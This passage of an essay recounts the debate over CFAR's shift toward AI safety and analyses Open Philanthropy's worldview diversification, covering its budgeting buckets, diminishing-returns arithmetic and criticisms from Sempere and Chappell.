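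Probably the better argument for the general workshops was that they could also attract people who then did important work on AI. The lawyer had complained that five years of rationality training had produced some happy families, an annual holiday party and a couple of research institutes. CFAR's defenders replied in the comments that Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn both attended workshops before they helped to found the Future of Life Institute and organise the Puerto Rico conference that later influenced Karnofsky. They also credited the conference with winning over Elon Musk, who pledged $10 million to AI safety. Nobody can say what Tegmark and Tallinn would have done without the workshops. All of this also happened while CFAR was officially neutral, so it helps the case against changing the mission too.

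In Schubert's terms, the people worried about recruitment defended cause-general work as a way to help AI safety. The lawyer wanted cause-general work too, but also wanted cause-divergence, with leaders and students who cared about different problems. The lawyer's concern that CFAR might stop changing its mind was a defence of cause-impartiality, which requires someone to keep checking the estimates. Few people in the exchange defended cause-agnosticism.

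### The replies

A supporter of the change answered that counting seminars misses the main benefit. If everyone in a group is dedicated to AI safety and knows the others are too, each person can make plans that depend on what the others will do. A researcher can start a two-year project and trust a colleague to do the second half. If CFAR kept presenting itself as roughly neutral, its staff, donors and students could no longer rely on each other this way. The supporter thought this benefit would be hard to measure and distrusted anyone confident that it was small.

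This is a good reason to build a committed group, but commitment also makes doubts harder to voice, because anyone who starts to doubt the case for focusing on AI risk lets down everyone whose plans depend on them. The supporter also hoped that CFAR's decision to drop neutrality would lead others to take AI more seriously. It may, but that would be the kind of persuasion by example that Salamon had said CFAR would avoid.

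Another defender argued that neutrality can distort teaching too. If good reasoning shows that AI risk comes first, the defender said, a centre that plays this down to seem open-minded is also changing its methods to suit its public image. This argument favours neither side, since the lawyer could say the same about a centre that overstates the case for AI risk.

The argument from honesty was more successful, and even some critics accepted it. One person who did not consider AI safety important disliked CFAR's goals but was glad it had been explicit about them. One donor had given less than they might have because CFAR seemed to favour certain causes while calling itself neutral. Now that CFAR had declared its aim, the donor would give nothing more, but offered to support a truly neutral institute more generously than they had ever supported CFAR. These reactions show that CFAR was right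 to state its aim, but not that the aim was right. The lawyer thought that if all the leaders were preoccupied with AI, CFAR should have recruited some who weren't.

An obvious compromise was to have two organisations, one general and one focused on AI. One reader suggested that the general one should keep the CFAR name, which was worth more to it. Salamon guessed that there wasn't enough money or staff for both, though Galef was about to launch a small spin-off called Convergence, which would host discussions between effective altruists and people in technology and academia and take no position on AI. Someone else proposed a thought experiment in which a general CFAR and an AI-focused CFAR worked separately for two years and then each wrote the other's curriculum. If the general one wrote the better course for AI researchers, the lawyer would be right.

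### What became of CFAR

CFAR never became a pure AI organisation. By December 2019, when its staff invited questions in *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), they were running general workshops alongside others called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. They did a lot of recruiting and education for AI alignment research, but "wouldn't be happy doing only that", and they suggested readers might ask whether CFAR should take a less general name. Shlegeris, in *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, wrote that the AI workshops also included a variety of material meant to help participants think more effectively.

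CFAR stayed open after losing small donors. According to the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy had given it more than $3.5 million by June 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $1.6 million, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $300,000, though these totals include money from before the change.

CFAR then went quiet for about five years. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon writes that from 2012 to 2020 she worked to give people in AI risk a community where they would feel less alienated. She then changed her mind about what kinds of organisation could make things better, in a way she finds hard to articulate. That she dates the community work to 2012 supports the view that CFAR's neutrality had always been partial.

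The lawyer's concern about measurement has held up best. CFAR's staff later acknowledged that they had kept or dropped lessons largely based on whether they themselves found them convincing, and too little based on whether the lessons helped anyone make lasting progress on an outside problem. AI safety was supposed to provide such a problem, but apparently it didn't do so reliably. A cause-neutral CFAR could have had the same trouble. There is less evidence that the AI focus narrowed what CFAR taught. The first achievement Salamon lists in *Comment reply*, part of a retrospective on why CFAR didn't get further, is learning to run workshops where people often "wake up" and become better able to reflect and choose. Such workshops could also benefit people with no interest in AI.

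The case for coordination is just as hard to judge. CFAR says it helped create the Bay Area rationalist community and the AI safety movement, and some people moved to the area after its classes. But the best-known example, the Puerto Rico conference, took place almost two years before the mission changed. The promise of clarity had mixed results. One CFAR insider admitted in a retrospective that CFAR tended to avoid disappointing anyone's hopes in its public statements and fundraisers, when it should have set out which priorities came first. Another person who had spoken for CFAR disputed that this described their own efforts.

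CFAR announced its return in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, with pilot workshops in California in November 2025 and near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. It now asks people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality" instead of "the Center", because it no longer wants to look like the one official home of rationality training.

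## How Open Philanthropy's worldview diversification works

By 2016 Karnofsky took AI risk very seriously, but Open Philanthropy, which he led, kept funding malaria nets, campaigns to help caged hens, and criminal justice reform. The organisation had grown out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). In November 2025, having directed over $4 billion, it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and linked the change to its goal of helping more donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

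Karnofsky explained Open Philanthropy's mix of causes in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs, perhaps impossible to evaluate, that favours a certain kind of giving. People with different worldviews may disagree about facts, such as how many hens a campaign helps, and about morality, such as how much a hen matters. They may also disagree about method, such as whether to trust an expected-value calculation built on guesses. These disagreements are hard to separate. Two donors may both think that the far future matters most, but one funds work on AI while the other buys malaria nets because they think nobody can predict the far future.

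Worldview diversification means putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible. It does not require equal shares.

### The case for a single bet

Karnofsky started with the argument against his own policy. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of a year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate cage-free campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years (200 × 2 × 0.25), at one cent each.

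If a hen-year matters as much as a human year, the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets. If a human year matters 100 times as much as a hen-year, the campaigns still do about 100 times as much good, and the two do equal good per dollar only if it matters about 10,000 times as much. If hens do not suffer in any way that matters morally, the campaigns do no good. Karnofsky thought the right ratio was unlikely to fall in the narrow range where the two are similar.

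He thought the same probably applied to comparisons with global catastrophic risks, though those numbers are much less certain. If one worldview is 10,000 times better than the others when it is right, a 1% chance that it is right still makes it about 100 times better in expectation, so a funder who wants to do the most good should give all its money to the causes that worldview favors.

Investors diversify because losing all their money is much worse than failing to double it. A foundation that backs the wrong worldview does little good, but it suffers nothing comparable to bankruptcy. Karnofsky wanted Open Philanthropy to be neutral about this kind of risk, so he needed other reasons to spread its money across worldviews.

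### Uncertainty and diminishing returns

Karnofsky began with his uncertainty about which worldview was best. He suspected that any of several might look best if he thought more intelligently about the evidence he already had, partly because reasonable people knew the arguments for each one and still rejected it. Overall, he tended to think of the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark" of expected value. Some people think that working on the far future is the best bet even if there is a 99% chance that the arguments for it are wrong, because so much is at stake if they are right. Karnofsky objected that they leave themselves no realistic way to change their minds.

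The most debatable step in the essay is Karnofsky's judgment that the worldviews are roughly comparable in value. The hen calculation puts them far apart, and he considered the estimates behind it fairly informed, if imprecise. He still judged the worldviews comparable because he doubted the whole method of multiplying such numbers together, though he admitted that he found this doubt difficult to model formally. A rationalist who trusts the method more than he does will not reach the same conclusion.

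His other premise was that returns diminish quickly. He guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year would pay for the best opportunities in a field such as farm animal welfare or AI risk and help attract other funders. Beyond that, giving ten times as much might do only twice as much good. Cash transfers to poor people were an exception, because so many people could receive them.

Suppose a funder with $100 million is choosing among ten worldviews. Putting $10 million into any of nine does one unit of good, and putting it into the tenth does five. An equal split produces 5 + 9 = 14 units. Giving all $100 million to the best worldview produces only 10, because ten times the money does only twice the good. The funder does 40% more good by spreading the money, even though it knows which worldview is best.

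The equal split's lead disappears when the best worldview is nine times as good as each of the others, because an equal split and a single bet then both produce 18 units. But an equal split is seldom ideal. If every tenfold increase in spending doubles the good done, whatever the starting amount (a stronger assumption than Karnofsky made), the funder can find the best division by moving money until the next dollar would do equal good in each worldview.

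| Best worldview compared with each other one | Units if it gets everything | Units from an equal split | Its share in the ideal split | Units from the ideal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as good | 4 | 11 | 23% | 11.2 |
| 5 times | 10 | 14 | 53% | 15.7 |
| 10 times | 20 | 19 | 75% | 24.5 |
| 100 times | 200 | 109 | 99% | 201.7 |

In Karnofsky's example, then, the favoured worldview should get about half the money. If it is 100 times as good as the others, the funder loses less than 1% of the possible good by giving it everything. Karnofsky conceded that if one worldview's opportunities are orders of magnitude better, that probably outweighs diminishing returns.

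He also considered what happens if the estimates are badly wrong. Suppose that an unknown one of the ten worldviews really produces 1,000 units from its first $10 million, and another produces nothing. An equal split always funds the one worth 1,000, so it produces at least 1,008 units. A single bet on the apparent favourite has a 10% chance of producing 1,000 units from its first $10 million, a 10% chance of producing none and an 80% chance of producing the expected five. That averages 104 units, or 208 from the full $100 million, so the equal split does nearly five times as much good in this case.

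The result depends on the surprise being equally likely in every cause. Once the funder accounts for the possible surprise, the favourite is worth 104 units on average and each of the others about 101, so most of the favourite's lead disappears before the funder allocates any money. Someone who thinks the hidden 1,000 is far more likely to be in AI safety than in nets or cage-free campaigns would still have reason to concentrate funding on AI safety.

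Karnofsky thought his policy made no sense for a person giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. The engineer with $10,000 can therefore agree with the whole essay and give everything to AI safety, and so can a rationalist with $10 billion who is confident enough that AI safety is far better than other causes.

### A bargain between worldviews

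The expected-value argument assumes that a funder can measure benefits to hens, people and future generations in the same units. Karnofsky was not sure that anyone could, so he offered another argument, in which a different person holds each worldview and no amount of evidence would make these people agree.

If they negotiated behind a veil of ignorance, before any of them knew who would be rich, they might agree to share. Whoever ended up with vastly more money than the others would put some into each person's favourite cause, up to the point of diminishing returns. With ten people and the same $100 million, the rich person would give each cause $10 million. This would do half as much good for the rich person's own cause as spending all $100 million on it, but the other nine causes would each get $10 million when they might have got nothing.

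If all ten are equally likely to get rich, the deal is attractive to each of them. Without it, each has a 10% chance of two units of good for their cause, or 0.2 units in expectation, while the deal guarantees each of them one unit. They don't have to agree on how many hens are worth a human, because each person judges the deal only in their own units.

Open Philanthropy was in the rich person's position, and Karnofsky thought it should act as if it had made the deal. This challenges a single-cause funder more directly than the arithmetic about ten worldviews, because the funder would have to give some money even to causes it thinks much less important. But nobody actually made the deal, and a funder who does not feel bound by hypothetical promises can decline. Karnofsky presented the idea as a rough outline of an appealing principle, and thought such deals deserved some weight when there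 was no solid way to compare the good done.

### Reasons that apply to a large organisation

One of Karnofsky's practical reasons was option value, the benefit of being able to change course. Hiring specialists and getting to know a field takes years, so a funder that works on only one cause cannot quickly move to another. Karnofsky had recently changed his mind about AI risk and thought it very possible that another worldview would look much stronger in ten years. Keeping a cause open also took few people. He saw a huge benefit in having one full-time employee per cause, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give feedback, and rapidly diminishing returns after that.

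Working on several causes also makes a funder useful to more donors. A foundation that funds only AI safety can advise people who have already chosen that cause, while one with experience in bed nets, hen welfare and pandemics can help anyone who shares its general approach. Karnofsky hoped that this would eventually influence philanthropy as a whole. There is now some evidence that a broader funder is useful to more donors. Coefficient Giving directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 before the year ended (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

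A funder that backs a single long shot also learns little about its own judgement. Suppose a well-chosen cause has a 20% chance of a major success. A funder with one such cause will probably see no success and won't know whether it chose badly or was unlucky. With ten independent causes, it has an 89% chance of at least one success, so a complete failure would suggest that something is wrong. Karnofsky admitted that ten was still a small number of bets and that they all relied on the same people's reasoning. He also hoped that his staff would learn things from faster-moving causes, such as criminal justice reform, that they could use in slower ones. He hoped, too, that a varied portfolio would keep the work interesting and make the funder's motives easier for outsiders to understand.

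Worldview diversification didn't force Open Philanthropy to make hard choices in 2016. It had enough money for every grant that looked strong by the standards of its cause and at least reasonably likely to compete with cash transfers, so it gave up little by spreading its money across causes.

### Dividing the money into buckets

In January 2018, Open Philanthropy published a tentative framework for setting budgets, as it planned to give much more in the following years. In it, Karnofsky compared two approaches. Under the default approach, a funder measures every grant in one unit, such as lives improved per dollar, and funds the best. Under the diversifying approach, it divides its capital into buckets and uses a different measure for each.

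Open Philanthropy named three main worldviews. Long-termists judge a grant by how much it improves the odds of a good long-term future for civilisation. People who hold the other two worldviews look for benefits within roughly the next 50 years. One group counts only humans, while the other generally gives fish, birds and mammals at least 1% of a human's moral weight. Long-termists may disagree about animals too, but Karnofsky thought they would mostly want the same grants, so he treated them as one group.

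Karnofsky had several objections to using one unit for all three, and the oddest is that the choice of unit can reverse the answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken matters 1% as much as a human and a 50% chance that it does not matter at all. On average a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human, so helping 300,000 chickens beats helping 1,000 humans. Measured in chickens, the same beliefs give a 50% chance that a human is worth 100 chickens and a 50% chance that a human is worth an astronomical number, say a billion. On average a human is then worth about 500 million chickens, so helping even one human beats helping 300,000 chickens. He found the first calculation more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing it.

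He also thought that the default approach begged the question against people who distrust speculative calculations. They think that guesses about the distant future should not decide where money goes, but the default approach uses those same guesses to evaluate their objection. By then Karnofsky thought there was easily a 10% chance that he would come to consider preventing extinction at least a trillion times as valuable as a count of present-day lives saved would imply. A 10% chance of a trillionfold increase multiplies the expected value by at least 100 billion, which outweighs almost everything else in the calculation, so he expected the default approach to commit nearly all the money to long-termist causes.

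Karnofsky added what he called the outlier opportunities principle. Suppose a funder has $100 million, and cage-free campaigns improve 1,000 chicken-years per dollar while GiveWell's charities improve one human year for $500. If a chicken-year counts for 0.5% of a human year, the campaigns do the equivalent of improving five human years per dollar, so they are 2,500 times as cost-effective and get all the money. Then someone finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve two million human years for $1 million, and nobody else will pay for it. At two human years per dollar, the treatment is 1,000 times as cost-effective as the usual human charities but only 40% as cost-effective as the campaigns, so the default approach rejects it.

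The principle favours funding the treatment. The chickens would lose 1% of the benefit they would have received from the $100 million, while the human-centred worldview would gain ten times what the full $100 million would have achieved at GiveWell's charities. Karnofsky found the intuitive case strong but did not know how to apply the principle in practice. He suggested that the first money spent under any worldview might often be unusually effective, because it pays for staff to find the very best grants. That would justify a small programme in each worldview more easily than a large one.

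### How big each bucket should be

The simplest solution would be to make the buckets equal in size. This would avoid many of the problems, but Karnofsky called it blunt and unprincipled and proposed several adjustments.

A funder should give more to the worldviews it finds more credible. It can estimate its credence in a worldview by asking how likely it would be to endorse that worldview after long reflection. It should also consider how much is at stake. If it has 80% credence in one worldview and 20% in another whose opportunities are 1,000 times as good, dividing the money by credence gives the second worldview a fifth, while the default approach gives it nearly everything. Karnofsky expected to settle somewhere in between.

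Open Philanthropy also considers deals that the worldviews might make if they were people. Long-termists and near-termists could agree to grow the long-termist bucket if the risk of civilisation permanently collapsing within 100 years turns out to be above one level, and to shrink it if the risk is below another. A fairness agreement is a deal of this kind that they would have made before they knew much about the risks. The funder now honours it using what it has learned. Karnofsky thought such agreements would favour the long-termist bucket. If Open Philanthropy was right about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, this was an unusually good time to influence the long-term future, and few other philanthropists were trying.

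Some buckets would exist for practical reasons. Karnofsky expected to recommend at least $50 million a year each for scientific research and policy work, so that Open Philanthropy could attract good advisers and staff in both. He also wanted about 10% of the money to go to "straightforward charity", which meant helping people in need without relying on exotic reasoning. This money would mostly go to charities that GiveWell recommended.

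The worldview about helping humans soon did not by itself guarantee funding for nets. Karnofsky saw that someone holding it might prefer unconventional grants, and that reducing catastrophic risks could be worthwhile for the sake of people alive today, the only people counted in the $12.50 example. He supported a separate bucket because he tended to trust people more when they visibly gave up something to help the poor, and thought that a version of himself less steeped in AI risk would distrust a funder that did not. His fellow board members mostly did not share that reasoning, but worried that they might deceive themselves if they funded only ambitious projects.

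Once the buckets exist, a grant competes only with others in the same bucket. A long-termist grant, for example, doesn't have to beat a cage-free campaign, but it does have to do more good per dollar, by long-termist standards, than the last dollar the bucket would otherwise spend. Specialists can therefore plan around stable budgets, and the funder makes the hard comparisons between buckets only when it divides the capital.

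For those comparisons, staff would write down their preferred allocations, discuss their disagreements and give summaries to the funders of Good Ventures, who made the final decision. Karnofsky expected long-termist buckets to get more than half of the money. The process produced a recommendation of $75 million for GiveWell's charities in 2017. Half of the 10% for straightforward charity was a fixed share of each year's giving, and GiveWell could advise on how quickly to spend the rest.

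Worldview diversification gave long-termist work the largest share of funding while reserving some for other causes. People who disliked it because it underfunded AI risk therefore had less to object to than the name suggests.

### Berger's defence and the 2025 version

Alexander Berger, who became co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy in 2021 and now runs Coefficient Giving, says the problem is that some causes have an internal logic that is both compelling and totalizing. He also used hens as his example. A funder who weights each rival view of how much hens matter by its probability will usually end up giving them all the money or none, and small changes in the guesses can flip the answer. Berger thought that hens might well matter and that the campaigns were cheap, so he wanted to put some of the money into them, but not all of it.

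He acknowledged that he had no decisive argument for this compromise. He trusted philosophy less than some of his critics did, and did not think a policy had to be derived from first principles to be right. He also thought long-termism should be much more popular. But he reported in 2021 that Open Philanthropy's long-termist team was spending well below its budget because it did not know where to put the money. So, at least at that time, spending on hen welfare and bed nets was not limiting AI safety grants.

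Berger preferred to have few worldviews, because a funder that makes an exception for every disagreement ends up copying the variety of the world and has no view of its own. For example, Open Philanthropy's researchers had estimated that advocacy for economic growth could be about as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, so it could compete with them in the same bucket. If they had found it a million times better, Berger said, the funder might have treated growth as a separate worldview and given it perhaps 20% of the portfolio, a figure he made up on the spot. A rationalist would presumably respond to such a finding by moving all the money, but Berger wanted to limit how much one calculation could decide.

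In a 2025 essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Berger gave current figures for the same dilemma. One dollar can prevent ten years of animal suffering, so the roughly $5,000 that saves a human life would prevent 50,000 years. Coefficient Giving tries to use shared units within each area of its work. Between areas, it divides the budget more by the weight it gives the underlying values, and Berger does not expect ever to fully resolve those judgements.

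The funder's latest explainer, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, keeps most of the 2016 reasoning but changes the emphasis. Karnofsky had started with expected value and was unsure whether different worldviews could be measured on a common scale. Coefficient Giving now considers the lack of a common scale the strongest argument for diversifying, though it calls this position controversial. It generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that the result will not maximise impact by any single standard.

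It also lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive one. Science is now listed as a worldview, whereas in 2018 Karnofsky gave it a bucket for practical reasons. The list therefore seems to depend partly on which programmes the funder has built and partly on which moral outlooks it finds plausible. Berger had already said that the funder's choices here were somewhat post hoc.

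Coefficient Giving has no precise formula for balancing the four, and says it might choose differently if it came to believe that one overwhelmingly dominated. A calculation showing that AI safety does 10,000 times as much good as bed nets would not be enough to convince it, because it doubts that the two can be measured in the same units. It would have to lose confidence in the other worldviews or give up its doubts about comparing them.

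## Objections to worldview diversification

Most of the detailed criticism of worldview diversification has come from effective altruists. Rationalists who think AI outweighs every other cause seem to have argued mostly about AI itself. When Raemon (2018) linked to Open Philanthropy's new budget framework on LessWrong, in *OpenPhil's "Update on Cause Prioritization / Worldview Diversification"*, nobody commented. While preparing a critique of effective altruism's history, Yudkowsky first wanted to check what Open Philanthropy had believed about AI, rather than how it divided its money (*Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*).

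### How much better must the best worldview be?

The simplest objection, which Karnofsky raised himself, is that one worldview may be far better than the rest. How much better it has to be for the objection to hold depends on how fast returns diminish. If ten times the money does twice the good at every level of spending, then each tenfold increase cuts the value of the next dollar to a fifth (2 ÷ 10).

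Suppose one worldview is five times as good as each of nine others. The funder should keep adding money to it until it has ten times as much as each of the others, because its next dollar then does a fifth as much good as before, the same as a dollar elsewhere (5 × 1/5 = 1). Its share of the money is then 10/19, or 53%. A worldview 25 times as good gets 100 times as much as each of the others, which is 100/109 of the total, or 92%. A worldview *k* times as good gets *k*^1.43 times as much as each of the others (1.43 is 1 divided by the base-10 logarithm of 5). At 100 times as good, it gets about 727 times as much, or 99% of the total.

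Comparing only a single bet with an equal split is cruder. A single bet (2*k* units) equals an equal split (*k* + 9) when the best worldview is nine times as good as the others, but the ideal share for that worldview is then 72%, so neither policy is best. With only four worldviews, the number Coefficient Giving now lists, a single bet starts to beat an equal split when the best worldview is about 5.8 times as good.

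All of this depends on a curve that Karnofsky offered as a rough intuition. The next table uses the same ten worldviews but changes the curve.

| Good done by ten times the money | A single bet beats an equal split if the best worldview is more than | Ideal share if it is 5 times as good | Ideal share if it is 100 times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as much | 36 times as good | 40% | 95% |
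| 2 times as much | 9 times as good | 53% | 99% |
| 5 times as much | 2.25 times as good | 96% | over 99.9% |

The curve determines whether the funder should diversify widely or barely at all if the best worldview is only five times as good, but it hardly matters if that worldview is 100 times as good. Someone who accepts the illustrative 400-fold lead of AI safety over malaria nets would give AI safety nearly all the money in every row. The EA Forum post *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* covers the limiting case in which returns do not diminish. A donor who maximises expected value then funds only the cause that looks best on average, however uncertain the estimate is.

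Effective altruists have argued over the ratio mainly in the case of animals. In 2023, a post called *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* argued that animal welfare dominates among causes with near-term benefits, and called for Open Philanthropy to raise animal welfare's share of this funding towards a majority over several years. The post put the gap between animal welfare and global health at a factor of about 1,000. Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in global health and wellbeing, replied that Open Philanthropy put the gap within one order of magnitude. She understood the larger figure to imply that moving a chicken to better farm conditions for 0.85 years was worth as much as a year of human life.

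Oehlsen gave several reasons for the lower number. The figure of 200 hens per dollar that Karnofsky used in 2016 was a quick calculation from the first successes of a few American campaigns. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had funded many of the strongest opportunities, and she thought the next grant was about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in a widely used analysis. Open Philanthropy also gave animals less moral weight than the research group Rethink Priorities did, and assumed a smaller difference between a good life and a bad one. She considered a factor of ten well within the margin of error.

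A factor of ten is still a lot. On Karnofsky's curve, if the last dollar spent on hens does five times as much good as the last dollar spent on people, the funder should multiply its spending on hens, relative to people, by ten. A funder that maximises expected value should act on its best estimate even if the margin of error is wide, although it would be wise to pay for a better estimate first. Oehlsen's more important answer was that Open Philanthropy did not know whether it should equalise returns between the two areas. It had a separate bar for each, and had not tested whether its methods produced consistent results across them. If it became confident that it should equalise returns, and large differences remained, she expected it to change the allocation after giving staff plenty of notice.

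Coefficient Giving now answers the dominance objection mainly by denying that the worldviews have a common measure. But without a common measure, nobody can say that the worldviews are close in value, as Karnofsky judged they were. This defence therefore replaces his judgment, and the calculations above no longer count for or against diversification.

### Sempere's missed trades

A funder that refuses to compare causes can waste money by the standards of every cause it supports. Nuño Sempere, an effective altruist who worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, showed in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) how this happens if each cause gets a fixed amount every year. He called a unit of good in one cause a "green" and a unit in the other a "red".

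Suppose every grant costs $1 million. In the first year, the funder chooses a grant that produces 10 greens over one that would produce 2 reds, and a grant that produces 3 reds over one that would produce 5 greens. If these choices reflect what it values, 10 greens are worth more than 2 reds, so a green is worth more than 0.2 reds. Likewise, 3 reds are worth more than 5 greens, so a green is worth less than 0.6 reds.

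In the second year, the green grants are worse and the red grants are better, but the budgets stay the same. Sempere showed that year only in pictures, so the following numbers are invented. The last green grant now produces 4 greens, and the best unfunded red grant would have produced 6 reds. By the same reasoning, a green must now be worth more than 1.5 reds. The funder's values have apparently changed by a factor of at least 2.5, although only the supply of good grants changed.

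The funder could have moved $1 million from red to green in the first year and $1 million back in the second:

| | Greens | Reds |
|---|---|---|
| First year: $1 million moves from red to green | +5 | −3 |
| Second year: $1 million moves from green to red | −4 | +6 |
| Total | +1 | +3 |

This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes things better by at least one standard and worse by none. The funder should make the trade even if nobody knows how many greens a red is worth. This makes the argument awkward for a funder that gives the lack of a common scale as its main reason to diversify.

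One reader replied on the EA Forum that worldview diversification combines the preferences of several agents, so nobody should expect it to maximise a single measure of value. Sempere answered that Open Philanthropy's money came from one person, and that he would be surprised if this person wanted to forgo such gains. Another reader pointed out that one person can hold several worldviews, and that there may be no uniquely best way to merge them. Sempere thought people could estimate how much they value different outcomes by reflection, much as they estimate probabilities. The reader objected that this assumes people have a single coherent set of values, which is most of what is in dispute.

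The reader may be right about values, but the trade in the table still works, because two people with nothing in common would both agree to it. The trade shows only that the budgets are too rigid.

A commenter in the EA Forum discussion pointed out that the same waste occurs with only one worldview. A malaria charity that must spend exactly $10 million every year will fund weak projects in a bad year and reject strong ones in a good year. The remedy is to let each worldview save money or borrow from its own future budget. Spending $1 million of green's second-year budget a year early would gain 5 − 4 = 1 green, and saving $1 million of red's first-year budget for the second year would gain 6 − 3 = 3 reds. The result is the same as with the trade, but neither worldview gives anything to the other.

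Open Philanthropy's 2018 framework already allowed part of this. Sempere quoted a passage from it as evidence that the funder had made the mistake he described, but the passage refers to buckets of capital, each with its own standard for deciding whether to make a grant now or keep the money for later. The option to save makes a bucket much less rigid than a fixed yearly budget. Sempere acknowledged that the real scheme was probably more sophisticated than the one he criticised, and that he knew little about the funder's internal workings.

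Trading between worldviews could still help, for instance when neither has savings, but it creates a new danger. Suppose AI risk looks more urgent every year under the AI worldview. Its bucket keeps borrowing from the factory farming bucket, to be repaid when the risk looks less urgent, which never happens. The commenter pointed out that the buckets exist partly to protect the animals' money in case the AI worldview is completely wrong, so the funder cannot rely on that worldview to judge how urgent AI risk is. The AI worldview could commit in advance to predictions that would make the risk look more or less urgent, but someone would have to work out those predictions. Sempere also disliked keeping the budgets fixed, because if AI risk looks increasingly urgent, the funder gives up more and more protection against extinction, as the AI worldview measures it, for each extra year of a better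 life for a farm animal.

Sempere considered a funder whose worldviews negotiate a fixed exchange rate, like parties in a parliament. He objected that the rate would be "dangling", meaning that it would depend on accidents such as which side bargained harder. He preferred that the funder decide directly how much it values each outcome and equalise the value of the last dollar spent across causes and years. The commenter replied that voting systems exist because people's preferences have no common unit, so a negotiated rate may be as principled as anything available.

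Sempere illustrated his worry about strange exchange rates with the case of a single surviving koala. If every other animal died, all the money in a bucket reserved for animals would go to the koala, however many people it could have helped. A reader answered that this is a reason to define buckets by values instead of by causes. Someone who cares about animals usually cares about humans at least as much, so the money in an animal-inclusive bucket would go to people instead of the koala. Open Philanthropy had defined its bucket this way, at least in writing.

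Keeping budgets steady also has practical benefits. One reader commented that if funding for animal welfare went from $100 million to $20 million to $300 million, few organisations could keep running. Sempere agreed, and suggested rebalancing every few years or treating committed money separately. He also admitted that nobody can yet make the comparisons he wants. He judged estimates to be fairly advanced for global health, just beginning for animals, and very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. He thought a foundation with tens of billions of dollars could improve them for less than $10 million. That seems a good investment even for someone who wants to keep the buckets, since better estimates would help them set saving rules and identify possible trades.

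### Chappell's case against the human-only bucket

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell supports worldview diversification, but in *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking* (2024) he objected that Open Philanthropy's list of worldviews did not justify its spending on global health. Malaria nets belonged under the near-termist worldview that counted only humans, so to justify buying them a donor apparently had to care only about the near future and give animals little weight because of their species. Chappell did not find either position especially plausible. A funder that agreed with him would have little reason to give that worldview any money, and nets would have to compete directly with work on factory farming and extinction.

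He thought that nets were worth supporting for another reason. A child who survives malaria grows up to work, raise a family and contribute to society, and these benefits are fairly reliable even though nobody can trace them all. Common sense favours helping poor people over helping enormous numbers of shrimp, and Chappell suspected that there might be good principles behind this that philosophers have not yet identified. He proposed three new buckets:

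- pure suffering reduction, which would contain most work on animal welfare;
- reliable global capacity growth, which would contain most of global health and development;
- high-impact long shots, which would contain work on AI and other existential risks.

Two questions separate them: how far to trust explicit expected-value calculations when the evidence is speculative, and how much good a healthy human life does for other people, compared with the good of simply relieving suffering. Chappell thought it more reasonable to be uncertain about these largely factual questions than about whether species or date of birth matters morally.

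The new buckets would change which causes some grants compete with. Pain relief for human fetuses and end-of-life care would compete with animal welfare for funding, because they reduce suffering without making anyone more capable. Scientific research, economic growth and perhaps efforts to raise birth rates would compete with malaria nets. Chappell found pandemic preparedness hard to place, since it is more robust than work on AI but has a lower expected value. People who put the chance of an AI takeover near 50% may also dislike having their cause classed as a long shot, though a particular project can be a long shot even if the danger is likely.

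Chappell presented the scheme as conservative in practice. One reader doubted this, arguing that a funder trying to build capacity would choose whom to help by how much they could contribute later, which might mean abandoning people in extreme poverty. The reader argued that such a funder would also spend much more on education, and would either lose interest in infant mortality or start promoting births.

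Chappell replied that differences in cost matter more than differences in what people will contribute. Suppose saving a life costs $5,000 in a poor country and an illustrative $5 million in a rich one. The person in the rich country would have to contribute 1,000 times as much to justify the extra cost. Chappell recalled that GiveWell had looked for good education programmes early on and found no promising ones. He considered preventing infant deaths an extremely cheap way to increase human capacity. Another reader wondered whether a poor society might do better with fewer children and more food and schooling for each. Chappell agreed that this would justify shifting money if true, but doubted that it was in most places.

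Another critic thought the scheme left out the main reason people fund global health, which is that saving a human life matters in itself. In Peter Singer's thought experiment, a passer-by should wade into a pond to save a drowning child, and nobody asks first how productive the child will be. Chappell answered that Singer's view allows other benefits to outweigh the child's life. He also saw no principled way to value saving a life beyond the good that the extra years bring to the person saved.

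This reply supports the critic more than Chappell seems to notice. Extra years bring a person goods such as pleasure, friendship and achievement, which are not reductions in suffering and mostly not contributions to global capacity. A retired woman's claim to ten more enjoyable years fits poorly in all three buckets. The critic suggested separate buckets for relieving pain and for saving lives, so that a donor could relieve the pain of 1,000 chickens rather than that of one elderly person, but still save the person's life rather than the chickens' lives.

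Coefficient Giving's current description of its global health worldview is somewhat closer to Chappell's than it used to be. It stresses evidence, feedback and measurable gains in wellbeing, and does not depend on ignoring animals or future people. But the funder also takes seriously the idea that human suffering is bad in a distinctive way, which Chappell would probably call prejudice in favour of our own species. His criticism matters to the wider dispute because worldview diversification justifies funding a cause only if the funder finds the worldview behind it credible. If the funder supports malaria nets only because it has a budget category for them, a rationalist can fairly call the arrangement a way to keep funding causes it already favoured.

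### Why small donors can ignore most of this

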